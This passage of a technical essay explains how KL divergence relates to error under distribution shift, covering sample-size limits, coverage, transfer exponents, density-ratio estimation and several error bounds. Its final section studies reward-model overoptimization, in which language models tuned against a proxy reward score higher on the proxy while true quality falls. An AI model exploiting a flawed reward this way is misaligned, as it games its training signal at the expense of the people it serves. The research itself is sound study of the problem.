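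The required sample size grows exponentially with the length of an example. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token adds 0.01 nats to the divergence, a 1,000-token text has a divergence of 10 nats, and importance sampling requires about exp(10), or 22,000, samples. A 2,000-token text requires about 485 million samples.

These figures are only rough. Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin flips as an example. For 1,000 flips, a coin with 57% heads has a divergence of 9.8 nats from a fair coin. The log density ratio has a standard deviation of 4.4 nats, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the sample size by about 80. With exp(9.8) samples, around half of the deployment sequences still have a density ratio above the sample size. Exceeding the density ratio of 98% of them takes about 130 million samples. A calculation based on the variance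 of the estimate gives 270 million, so exp(D) is the less realistic guide at this length. For much longer sequences, the fluctuations are small compared with D, and the variance calculation greatly overstates the sample size needed.

The worst case in the theorem depends on the whole text. If the loss depends only on the last sentence, the developers can use the density ratio of that sentence alone, and the rest of the text does not increase the required sample size.

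### Coverage

Two shifts with the same KL divergence can require very different numbers of samples. The implant shift has a divergence of 6.2 nats. So does a shift that restricts deployment to a region with 1/500 of the training probability, since ln 500 ≈ 6.2. A set of 5,000 training examples would contain about ten from that region but probably no implants.

The difference lies in the tail of the density ratio. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with the coverage profile:

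Cov_N = the probability, under Q, that the density ratio is at least N

A low value is good, despite the name. At N = 1,000, the value is 0.5 for the implant shift and zero for the restricted region.

The paper concerns language models that make several attempts at a problem. Here P is the distribution of a model's responses and Q is the distribution of responses in its training data. If a good response is k times rarer under the model than in the data, the model needs about k times as many attempts to produce it. The paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for "best-of-N" sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

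A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, but only weakly:

Cov_N ≤ D(Q‖P)/(ln N − 1), for N above e

The proof uses the density ratio r. The quantity ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, its average under Q is at most D, and it is at least ln N − 1 whenever r is at least N. Markov's inequality then gives the result. At 10 nats, this bound guarantees coverage of 0.1 only for N above exp(101). If the log density ratio is roughly normal, as for the coin flips, an N of about seven million is enough.

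Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and recorded KL divergence, coverage, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for larger N. During training, KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, so the version of a model with the lowest divergence was not always the best. With longer problems, final divergence grew in proportion to length, but final coverage at N = 16 did not change. This is good evidence that KL divergence can exaggerate the harm of length, though it comes from one artificial task and the comparisons of success stop at 12 attempts.

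The paper also explains how ordinary training can produce both infinite divergence and good coverage. Suppose a response occurs once in a million examples and the training data miss it. A model that matches the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, so the divergence of the data from the model is infinite. But Cov_N is only one in a million, because the response is just as rare in later use. Coverage becomes poor when the missed response is common in deployment, as implants are at the clinic.

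### When a missed region does no harm

The two-world argument assumes that either labelling of the missed region could be true, but developers often have reason to doubt this. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1 and Q uniform between 0 and 2, with a true label of 1 below 0.5 and 0 above. Half of Q's probability lies where P has none, so D(Q‖P) is infinite. But if the developers know that the rule is a threshold, they can infer from examples around 0.5 that every label between 1 and 2 is 0. A model that learns a threshold of exactly 0.5 makes no errors on either distribution, and one that learns 0.51 errs on 1% of training inputs and 0.5% of deployment inputs.

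KL divergence ignores which rules are possible, and transfer exponents are an attempt to take this into account. Kpotufe and Martinet introduced them in 2018, and Hanneke and Kpotufe developed the idea in 2019. Excess error means error above that of the best classifier in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest k for which some constant C satisfies

(excess deployment error)^k ≤ C × (excess training error)

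for every classifier in the class. In the example just given, k is 1, because no threshold's deployment error is more than 1.5 times its training error. Fitting n noiseless examples brings the training error down to roughly 1/n, so the deployment error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/k), apart from constants and logarithms.

A finite divergence can be worse than an infinite one by this measure. If the true threshold is still 0.5, Q is uniform between 0 and 1, and P has density 4|x − 0.5|, then training examples are rare near the threshold, but the divergence is only 0.31 nats. A threshold at distance a from 0.5 has a training error of 2a² and a deployment error of a, so k is 2. If 10,000 examples bring the training error down to 0.01%, the deployment error can be 0.7%, whereas it would be 0.005% in the example with infinite divergence.

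The transfer exponent depends on the true rule as well as the two input distributions, so developers cannot calculate it from unlabelled data alone. This limits its use as a warning, but it explains why many missed regions are harmless.

For models with a fixed number of parameters, Fisher information gives a more precise answer. It measures how sharply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable. They assume covariate shift and a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true label probabilities. With I_P and I_Q for the Fisher information in training and deployment, the excess log loss in deployment is,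 up to constants and a logarithm,

Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n

The inverse of I_P describes how uncertain the parameters are after training, and I_Q describes how much errors in them increase the loss in deployment. The paper proves a matching lower bound. For large enough n, no algorithm can guarantee an expected excess loss below one fiftieth of this quantity for all parameter values near a given point. The density ratio can be arbitrarily large.

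Suppose a label equals bx plus noise with variance 1, and training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In deployment, the mean input is 10. The divergence is 50 nats, so importance sampling would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples. But the Fisher information for b is the average of x², which rises only from 1 to 101. With 10,000 training examples, the expected excess log loss is about 101/20,000, or 0.005 nats.

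The same formula gives a large excess for the implant if the model has a separate parameter for implant images. Only one training example in a million carries information about that parameter, while half the deployment examples depend on it, so the ratio is 500,000. Reducing the excess to 0.0025 nats takes about 100 million training examples. Whether a missed region is dangerous therefore depends on how well the model can infer its labels from what it learns in other regions.

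The weak point is the assumption that the model is well specified. In the example with a mean of 10, almost all the training inputs lie between −4 and 4, so the data cannot show whether the straight line continues to 10. If the line bends at 5, the predictions will be badly wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice, and that weighting the examples by their density ratio is optimal in some of these cases if the ratios are bounded. Ben-David and colleagues' threshold classifiers are misspecified because no single threshold fits all the training labels.

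Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Even if they are, the theorems also require the Fisher information matrix to be invertible and the number of examples to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Large neural networks usually have redundant parameters, which make the matrix singular. A model that can represent the true rule may also not learn it in regions where there are no training data.

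### Choosing the training distribution

Developers who can choose their training data may want enough data from every region. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, prove that training on the uniform distribution U is best for the worst case among a particular set of deployment distributions. The set contains every distribution Q over a bounded set of possible inputs whose entropy is within γ nats of the maximum. This condition is the same as D(Q‖U) ≤ γ, because the entropy gap equals the KL divergence from U.

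The theorem compares training distributions on which the model has the same error, say 1%, and assumes that the errors are wherever they raise deployment error the most. Suppose 99% of training examples come from one half of the possible inputs and 1% from the other. A model with 1% training error could then be wrong on the entire second half. If deployment is uniform over that half, the model is always wrong, even though the deployment distribution is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from uniform over all inputs. With uniform training and the same 1% error, the worst deployment distribution at that distance gives an error of about 28%.

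Loukas and colleagues also give an upper bound on this worst case. When its free parameter is chosen optimally, the bound equals the upper end of the interval for bounded losses, with U as the training distribution. At 10 nats, the bound is below 1 only if the error under uniform training is below 0.0045%, so uniform training offers little protection against very concentrated deployment distributions.

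The proof assumes that a model can reach 1% error on any training distribution. With a limited number of examples, this is often easier on a narrow distribution than on a uniform one. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for finite samples or for the fact that some models learn certain rules more readily than others. They also acknowledge that the theorem matters less when developers know something about deployment.

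"Uniform" also needs a definition. A uniform distribution over pixel values produces almost nothing except static, so the set of possible inputs has to exclude such images. For continuous inputs, uniformity also depends on which quantity is measured, since tumours with uniformly distributed diameters do not have uniformly distributed volumes. When the existing data are uneven, the paper suggests giving rare examples more weight, with a cap so that a few of them do not dominate. This can help if the developers can estimate the density well, but no weighting can make up for an implant that appears in none of the images.

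## Experiments: measuring a shift and predicting the error it causes

Computing the intervals for a fixed model requires D(Q‖P), but developers normally have only labelled training examples and perhaps some unlabelled inputs from deployment. Unlabelled inputs contain no direct evidence of concept shift, so at best they give an estimate of D(Q_X‖P_X), the input term of the chain rule, and even that estimate is hard to obtain.

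### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

The usual method is to train a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, as Zech and colleagues did with their hospitals. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, then c/(1 − c) estimates the density ratio. For example, c = 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. The average of ln(c/(1 − c)) over fresh deployment inputs estimates the divergence.

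Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that estimating the divergence with a classifier typically works when the divergence is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. This problem, which they call a "density chasm", arises because the classifier's loss barely changes when an already large ratio increases. If a classifier gives every deployment input a ratio of 10⁴, raising the ratio to 10⁸ lowers its loss on those inputs by only 0.0001, but doubles the estimated divergence from 9.2 to 18.4 nats.

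The simplest example uses two normal distributions with the same mean, one a million times narrower than the other. The divergence of the narrow one from the wide one is 13.3 nats. The estimate of this divergence was still far from the true value with 10,000 samples from each distribution and only one parameter to fit. Over the range tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

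*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two normal distributions of variance 1, centred at m and −m. The true log ratio is 2m times the input. When m is 4, the divergence is 32 nats, and a thousand samples from each distribution have about a 94% chance of falling entirely on opposite sides of zero. If they do, a classifier can separate them perfectly, and its loss keeps falling as the estimated slope grows without limit, although the true slope is 8.

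Changing the loss function does not seem to help. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) introduced a loss that in theory might handle large divergences, but the errors grew with the true divergence much as they did under a standard loss. In *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018), which used artificial data with a known divergence, the classifier's estimates were inaccurate at every dimension tested. The same classifier could still help bring two distributions closer together in 1 and 10 dimensions, so inaccurate estimates can still be useful for training.

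Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turn one distribution into the other, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios. This nearly solved the example with the narrow distribution, using the same 10,000 samples, and gave accurate estimates of divergences above 30 nats in other artificial problems. But each classifier is trained on only its own part of the chain, and all of them must then be evaluated at the same input. A classifier can therefore be applied to inputs unlike its training data, which is itself a distribution shift. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that it can cause significant inaccuracies, and *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*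 (2026) raises the same concern.

A developer choosing between two training sets needs to know only which is closer to deployment. The 2026 paper suggests estimating the difference between the two divergences, which is simpler because it is a single average log ratio. This difference can rank the training sets, but it does not give the D(Q‖P) that the intervals require.

### What a sample can certify

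*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that uses N training inputs to report a lower bound on D(Q‖P). If the reported bound is correct with probability at least 99% whatever P and Q are, then for any P and Q it is at most ln N with probability at least 96%. This holds even if the method knows Q exactly.

The proof compares P with a slightly altered training distribution:

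1. Let P′ draw from Q with probability 1/N and from P otherwise. No input is more than N times as common under Q as under P′, so D(Q‖P′) is at most ln N.
2. With probability at least ¼, N draws from P′ include none from Q. In that case they look exactly like N draws from P.
3. If the procedure reported more than ln N on over 4% of samples from P, it would do so on over 1% of samples from P′, where the report would be false.

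A million training inputs can therefore certify at most 13.8 nats. Sample size also limits the hospital detector. If it had labelled all 22,062 NIH images and every Mount Sinai image correctly, the 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate would be 0.014%, which certifies only about 8.9 nats, however much the hospitals' image distributions differed.

An estimate can be accurate without a guarantee, as the telescoping estimates were. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that has no guarantee but does better in their experiments than estimators that have one. The theorem rules out only methods that reliably prove large divergences without assumptions about the distributions.

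To guarantee a fixed model's error, developers need an upper limit on D(Q‖P), but no finite sample can reliably provide a finite one. Let Q′ be the same as Q except for a tiny probability ε of inputs that never occur under P. Then D(Q′‖P) is infinite, but if ε is small enough, a sample from Q′ will almost certainly contain none of these inputs. A procedure whose upper limit is correct 99% of the time must return infinity on about 99% of samples from Q′, and therefore on about 99% of samples from Q, even if Q and P are identical.

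This example matters little in practice, because a region with probability ε can raise an error rate by at most ε. In a more troubling example, P is uniform over a trillion possible inputs and Q is uniform over an unknown 1% of them. The divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A thousand draws from Q would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look just like draws from P. But if a model has 1% training error and all of its mistakes fall in that 1% of inputs, its error rate in deployment is 100%.

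McAllester and Stratos also prove a theorem about entropy that shows how uncertain an estimate of the divergence from samples can be. When P is uniform over a trillion inputs, D(Q‖P) is ln(10¹²) minus the entropy of Q, so an upper limit on the divergence is equivalent to a lower limit on the entropy. By their theorem, a 99% upper limit based on how often inputs repeat among a thousand draws will exceed 9.5 nats at least 96% of the time, even when Q equals P and the divergence is zero.

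Developers can get an upper limit on the divergence D(Q‖P) only by assuming something about the distributions. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016), for example, studies distributions over a finite set of categories with a known limit on the density ratio. But if no kind of input is more than r times as common in deployment as in training, D(Q‖P) is at most ln r, and no samples are needed to show this. Under covariate shift, the same assumption limits the error in deployment to r times the error on the training distribution, which is often a better bound than the divergence gives.

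### Whether a larger divergence means a larger drop

A rough estimate of the divergence would still be useful if larger divergences came with larger losses of accuracy. Researchers first tested this on language tasks. In 2019, Elsahar and Gallé used domain classifiers, among other signals, to predict how much worse sentiment classifiers and part-of-speech taggers would perform on new kinds of text. Their best predictions were off by about two percentage points for sentiment and one for tagging. In 2021, Kashyap and colleagues compared twelve divergence measures across 130 pairs of text domains and found that simple comparisons of word frequencies were still strong baselines.

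*Accuracy on the Line*, also from 2021, found that, across many image classifiers, accuracy on a shifted test set was often close to a linear function of accuracy on the original one. This is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't link accuracy to divergence, because every model on such a line is evaluated on the same P and Q, and therefore at the same D(Q‖P).

The correlation between divergence and accuracy loss depends heavily on which shifts a study includes. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, created 292 shifts from three tabular datasets on income, credit and health. For each continuous feature, they split the data at the median, trained on one half plus a tenth of the other, and tested on the rest of that other half. The tested half makes up one eleventh of the training distribution, so the divergence is always ln 11, or 2.4 nats.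 They also swapped the halves, which gives the same divergence. If older patients are harder to diagnose, testing on the older half raises the error and testing on the younger half lowers it. Over all 292 shifts, including those made by removing a category, the change in average error ranged from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 21.

Developers can also use a model's confidence to predict its accuracy. Average thresholded confidence, for example, sets a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on training inputs as often as the model is right. The predicted accuracy is then the share of deployment inputs on which its confidence exceeds that threshold. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tested four such methods on image classifiers. For all but one special kind of training, the predictions were off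 by an average of 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the method. But the methods overestimated accuracy in 71% to 90% of cases, and by more when the true accuracy was lower, which is when overestimates matter most. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) repeated the comparison on mostly the same datasets and got nearly identical results.

### A critic that disagrees with the model

Rosenfeld and Garg instead give an upper bound on the error rate. It uses labelled training examples, unlabelled deployment inputs and a second classifier, the critic, which is trained to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on deployment inputs minus the rate at which they disagree on training inputs.

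If the critic happened to be the true labelling rule, disagreement with it would be error, and the discrepancy would be exactly R_Q − R_P. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that its discrepancy is no larger than that of the critic they find. With n_P training and n_Q deployment examples, their bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_Q ≤ (error on the training-distribution sample) + (measured discrepancy) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ)/(2 n_P n_Q))

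Suppose a model has 5% error on held-out training data, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 30% of deployment inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, and the bound is 5 + (30 − 2) + 3.4 = 36.4%.

They justify the assumption by noting that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail. If some simple rule for labeling the data would give the model a very high error, the true labels may follow that rule, so a high bound is appropriate. If no simple rule would, the true labels probably don't either. The critics are linear functions of either the network's internal features or its logits, the scores that determine the network's answer. Earlier work had shown that linear functions of such features can often classify well after a shift.

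The tests covered 11 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite images and medical images, with both natural and artificial shifts. With logits, and excluding networks with domain-adversarial training, the bound held in 98.9% of cases, or about one failure in 90. Many of these cases share a dataset, so they are not independent tests. The bound was also loose, exceeding the true error by about 15 percentage points on average. Dropping the sampling term reduced the average gap to 9 points, but the bound then held in only 76% of cases.

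Domain-adversarial training, which keeps a discriminator from telling which hospital an example came from, can make a critic's discrepancy small even when the model's error is large. A discriminator could use a critic with a large discrepancy to tell the hospitals apart, by checking whether the critic agrees with the model, so training against discriminators makes every critic's discrepancy small. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure, and with logits their bound held in only 75% of these cases.

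Testing whether the assumption was true requires labels. Using them, Rosenfeld and Garg showed with high probability that it was true for more than half the datasets, and they never found a statistically clear violation. Developers who need the bound because they have no labels cannot run this test until they get some.

### Discounting the overlap

Mishra and Liu's overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) is meant to make the critic less pessimistic. The original critic is trained to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs, and these goals conflict where the two kinds of input look alike. ODD first trains a domain classifier to estimate the probability c that an input came from deployment, then multiplies the reward for disagreeing on each deployment input by c.

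If the domain classifier is accurate, the weight c is r/(1 + r) for an input with density ratio r. An input equally common in both distributions has a weight of 0.5, and one that never occurs in training has a weight of 1. Ratios of a thousand and a million both give weights close to 1, so the difficulty of estimating large ratios hardly matters.

The new assumption is that the model does no worse in deployment than in training within the overlapping region. This can fail even under covariate shift. Suppose half of training patients are hard to diagnose, and the model has a 10% error rate on them and makes no errors on the rest. If hard patients make up 70% of patients in deployment, all the inputs overlap, but the error rises from 5% to 7%.

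The table shows Mishra and Liu's results for both methods, with δ = 0.01. "Gap" is the average difference between the predicted and true error, in percentage points.

| Bound | Input to the critic | Held, other training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg | features | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | logits | 98.9% | 15.3 | 75.0% | 8.8 |
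| Mishra and Liu | features | 98.9% | 25.4 | 93.3% | 16.6 |
| Mishra and Liu | logits | 93.4% | 11.9 | 73.3% | 7.4 |

With logits, ODD reduces the gap by about 3 points for ordinary networks but fails in 6.6% of cases, more than the 1% that δ permits. The failures were mild, with accuracy on average about 3 points below the guaranteed level. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. The older bound still seems preferable for users who need a guarantee. Mishra and Liu also report positive results for ODD on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. However, extending either method to language models that write free text would require a new definition of disagreement.

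### Pairing training and deployment examples

When deployment inputs never occur in training, the probability of a label given such an input is undefined under P, and so is the label term of the chain rule. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones.

They use optimal transport, which pairs training inputs with deployment inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. (Their version adds a small KL penalty, which makes the best pairing unique.) The covariate shift S_cov is the cost of this pairing, and the concept shift S_con is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. Their bound is

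R_Q ≤ R_P + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_con

where L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the output and the label. For absolute error, L and L′ are both 1.

The bound can be loose even for a perfect model. Suppose a patient's stay increases by exactly 0.2 days for each year of age, the model predicts stays by this rule, and deployment patients are ten years older than training patients. If we ignore the small penalty, S_cov is 10, so the first shift term is 2 days. The paired patients' stays also differ by 2 days, so S_con is 2, although the relation between age and stay has not changed. The bound is therefore 4 days, but the model's error is zero.

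Estimating S_con requires labels from deployment, which would also give the deployment error directly. The bound can still help to explain an error by dividing it between changed inputs and changed labels. Estimating S_cov is also difficult, because with d features the upward bias of the standard estimate shrinks only like N^(−1/d). With 20 features, halving the bias takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia subtract an estimate of the bias, obtained by measuring the distance between two halves of the same dataset.

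Their test on real data used measurements of the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. They trained a small neural network on the largest of 180 enzyme families, using 20 features, and computed the bound for each of the other 179. In a plot, the errors are fairly close to the bounds and mostly below them. The paper doesn't count the failures or report an average gap, so its claim that the bound is tight rests on the appearance of one plot. The estimates for individual families are also uncertain, because there were only 9,000 measurements in all, an average of 50 per family.

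### Reweighting with the smallest possible divergence

Amoukou and colleagues estimate the deployment error instead of bounding it. Their method, Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA), gives each labelled training example a weight and computes the model's weighted error. EPA chooses weights that reproduce certain averages measured on the deployment inputs while staying as close as possible to equal weights, as measured by KL divergence.

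The solution has weights proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(x)), where Φ(x) lists the matched features and ξ is a list of fitted numbers. This is exponential tilting again, but towards the features that changed instead of towards high losses. The deployment distribution also has the right averages, so the chosen reweighting has divergence at most D(Q_X‖P_X), apart from sampling error. With n training examples, its divergence from equal weights is also at most ln n, so EPA can give an answer even when the real divergence is infinite.

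The portable radiographs from Mount Sinai illustrate EPA's advantage over a KL bound. Suppose a model's error is 4% on emergency records and 0.77% on the others. Emergency records are 7.2% of the total, so the overall error is 1%. If their share rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.66 nats, and the exact KL interval for the new error is 0 to 27%. EPA, matching only the share of emergency records, would multiply their weight by about seven and correctly estimate the new error at 2.4%.

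Choosing which features to match is the difficult part. If half the deployment inputs are at −2 and half at 2, a reweighted sample with half its inputs at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean. But classifiers with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5 disagree on half of the deployment inputs and on none of the reweighted ones. Amoukou and colleagues prove that matching works if the disagreement between any two classifiers in the class is a linear function of the matched features. The estimated error then differs from the true error by at most the error of the best joint classifier for the reweighted and deployment distributions. This bound again cannot be measured without deployment labels.

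For decision trees, an exact match would require a feature for every region that any tree could create, which is infeasible. EPA instead divides each feature and the model's prediction into ten bins and matches the share of examples in each bin. This ignores most combinations of features, so the theorem no longer applies exactly.

EPA nevertheless did well with boosted decision trees on tabular data. Across the 292 shifts, its estimates were off by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on average, depending on how much the error had changed. The KL interval would often be useless here. The median splits have a KL divergence of 2.4 nats, at which a model with 10% training error could have any deployment error from 0 to 100%. When the researchers also changed the proportion of positive labels, from 20% in training to 50% in deployment, EPA's average error was 3 to 6 points. A simpler method, which uses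 a domain classifier's density ratios as weights, was off by 10 to 25 points.

The third test used American census data from different states and years. The task was to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Where the model's error had risen by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 for the other methods tested.

Because EPA gives an estimate without a margin, it has no failure rate to compare with those in the table. The closest equivalent is how often it correctly warned that the error would rise. Across the 292 shifts, it detected 76.5% of the harmful ones and gave false alarms for 5.6% of the harmless ones. On the census data, it detected 97.8% of the shifts, all of which raised the error, so false alarms were impossible.

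### What replaces the divergence

All four methods gain precision by ignoring differences that do not affect the model or that its developers do not expect to matter. For example, a critic that receives only logits cannot use the laterality labels on an X-ray unless they change the model's scores.

A bound based on logits can be far too low, as in the clinic where half the patients have an implant. The divergence there is 6.2 nats, so the KL bound allows a model with 1% training error to be wrong on every image. If the model ignores the implants, and its logits have the same distribution on images with and without them, every critic that uses logits has a discrepancy of zero. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is then close to 1% when the samples are large. But in one of the two worlds with opposite labels for implant images, the true error is about 50%. Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption excludes that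 world, as does ODD when it uses only logits, but the unlabelled images do not.

A critic with access to the network's internal features might detect the implants and produce a higher bound, which is one reason to accept the much larger gaps in the table for features. EPA would reveal a problem if the developers recorded implants as a feature, since no weighting of images without implants can produce a sample in which half the patients have them. EPA then matches the nearest achievable averages, so users need to check how far these are from the real averages before they trust the estimate. Chen and Xia's method would detect the changed labels, but only because it requires labels from the clinic.

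With labels, the two worlds are easy to tell apart. On a hundred randomly chosen images from the clinic, a model with 1% error would make about one mistake and a model with 50% error about fifty.

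## Experiments with reward models, where the divergence is known

Developers of language models often create a distribution shift themselves and can measure it, whereas hospitals have to estimate how far their patients differ from the training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred responses higher. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

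The reward model is a fixed predictor of human judgement. P is the distribution of prompts and responses before the language model is adjusted, and Q is the distribution afterwards. If the prompts stay the same, only the responses change. People would still judge any given response the same way, so this is a covariate shift. Both versions of the language model assign a probability to every token, so the developers can calculate the density ratio of any response exactly. The average of its logarithm over responses from the adjusted model estimates D(Q‖P), which avoids the difficulty classifiers have in estimating large ratios.

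This is also a severe test, because the developers choose Q to raise the reward model's scores. Some responses score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and this choice of Q makes both kinds more common.

### Two ways to raise the score

The first method is to train the language model with a penalty on the divergence. The developers look for the Q with the highest value of

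E_Q[score] − β D(Q‖P)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. By the Donsker–Varadhan identity with g = score/β, this equals β log E_P[exp(score/β)] − β D(Q‖P_g). Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q is P_g, the exponentially tilted distribution. For a hospital, tilting was an unlikely worst case. Here it is the goal of the training, although real training only approximates it.

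The second method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. Without ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density ratio is n × uⁿ⁻¹ and

D(Q‖P) = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

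with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Researchers used this as an exact formula for years, but it is only an upper bound when the possible responses are few. If the best response has a probability of 10%, best-of-n returns it almost every time when n is large, and the divergence levels off at ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with 200 possible outputs, the best three of which have probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10. The divergence levels off until n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the next better output.

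Suppose the scores have a normal distribution and n is 16. The divergence is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, so the sub-Gaussian bound, √(2σ²D), limits the rise in the average score to 1.92 standard deviations. The actual rise is the expected maximum of 16 normal draws, which is 1.77. Tilting would achieve the same rise with only 1.56 nats, but best-of-16 never makes any response more than 16 times as common. A tilted distribution at 1.84 nats makes responses four standard deviations above the mean about 340 times as common.

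### Mroueh's theorem

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula for best-of-n is an upper bound under weaker conditions than earlier work had needed. The proof writes the scores as functions of exponential random variables and applies the data-processing inequality. Combining the result with the sub-Gaussian bound gives

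increase in average score ≤ √(2σ²(ln n − (n − 1)/n))

The same bound holds for training with a penalty, with the measured D(Q‖P) inside the root. Reward models can usually output any number, so the bound depends on the tail of the score distribution under the original language model. Mroueh points out that no training algorithm can violate this bound.

If the loss is the negative of the reward, this is a bound in sense (a), because no language model within D nats can improve the reward by more than this amount. The bound holds for any reward with sub-Gaussian tails under P. When the reward is human judgement, it limits both how much the adjustment can help and how much it can hurt.

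To say more about people's judgement (the true reward), we need to know how it relates to the reward model's score (the proxy). If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, then best-of-n can change its average error by at most 2εV, where V is the total variation distance between P and Q. For n = 16, V is at most 0.78. With an ε of half a standard deviation, the true reward in the normal example must therefore rise by at least 1.77 − 0.78, or 0.99. The weakness of this bound is that the reward model has to be accurate even on responses that the original language model almost never produces, and nobody can check this with samples from P.

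Mroueh also proves that, under penalised training, the true reward lags behind the proxy if the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows with the divergence. But this assumption already contains the effect that the theorem is meant to explain. Experiments are needed to test whether reward models behave this way.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter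 language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty set to zero in most runs.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for √D(Q‖P), and with α and β now standing for fitted constants, these curves described the results well:

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Gain is gone at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | 4 times the peak's KL |
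| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | d = exp(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The last column follows from the formulas. If best-of-n peaks at 2 nats, for example, then at 8 nats it is no better than the original model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It still fit when they then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so it worked as a prediction, which is unusual for a fitted curve.

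Scores on individual questions are much less regular than the averages. For example, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score (0.23) was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of a hundred was about a tornado, and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about a pothole, and had a gold score of 0.55.

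Larger reward models gave better results, and the constants changed smoothly with size, so the height of the peak was predictable. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

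Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Training can change a model's wording in ways that affect neither score, and these changes add to the divergence, just as differences in irrelevant pixels do for X-rays. Adding a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early. It raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but not the gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

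The gold scores had a variance of 1 under the original model. If they were roughly normal, then under the theorem the average gold score could rise or fall by at most √2 × d. Both curves eventually fall faster than this, so although they summarise the measured range, neither can hold at every divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning also rises too steeply near zero, where Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold.

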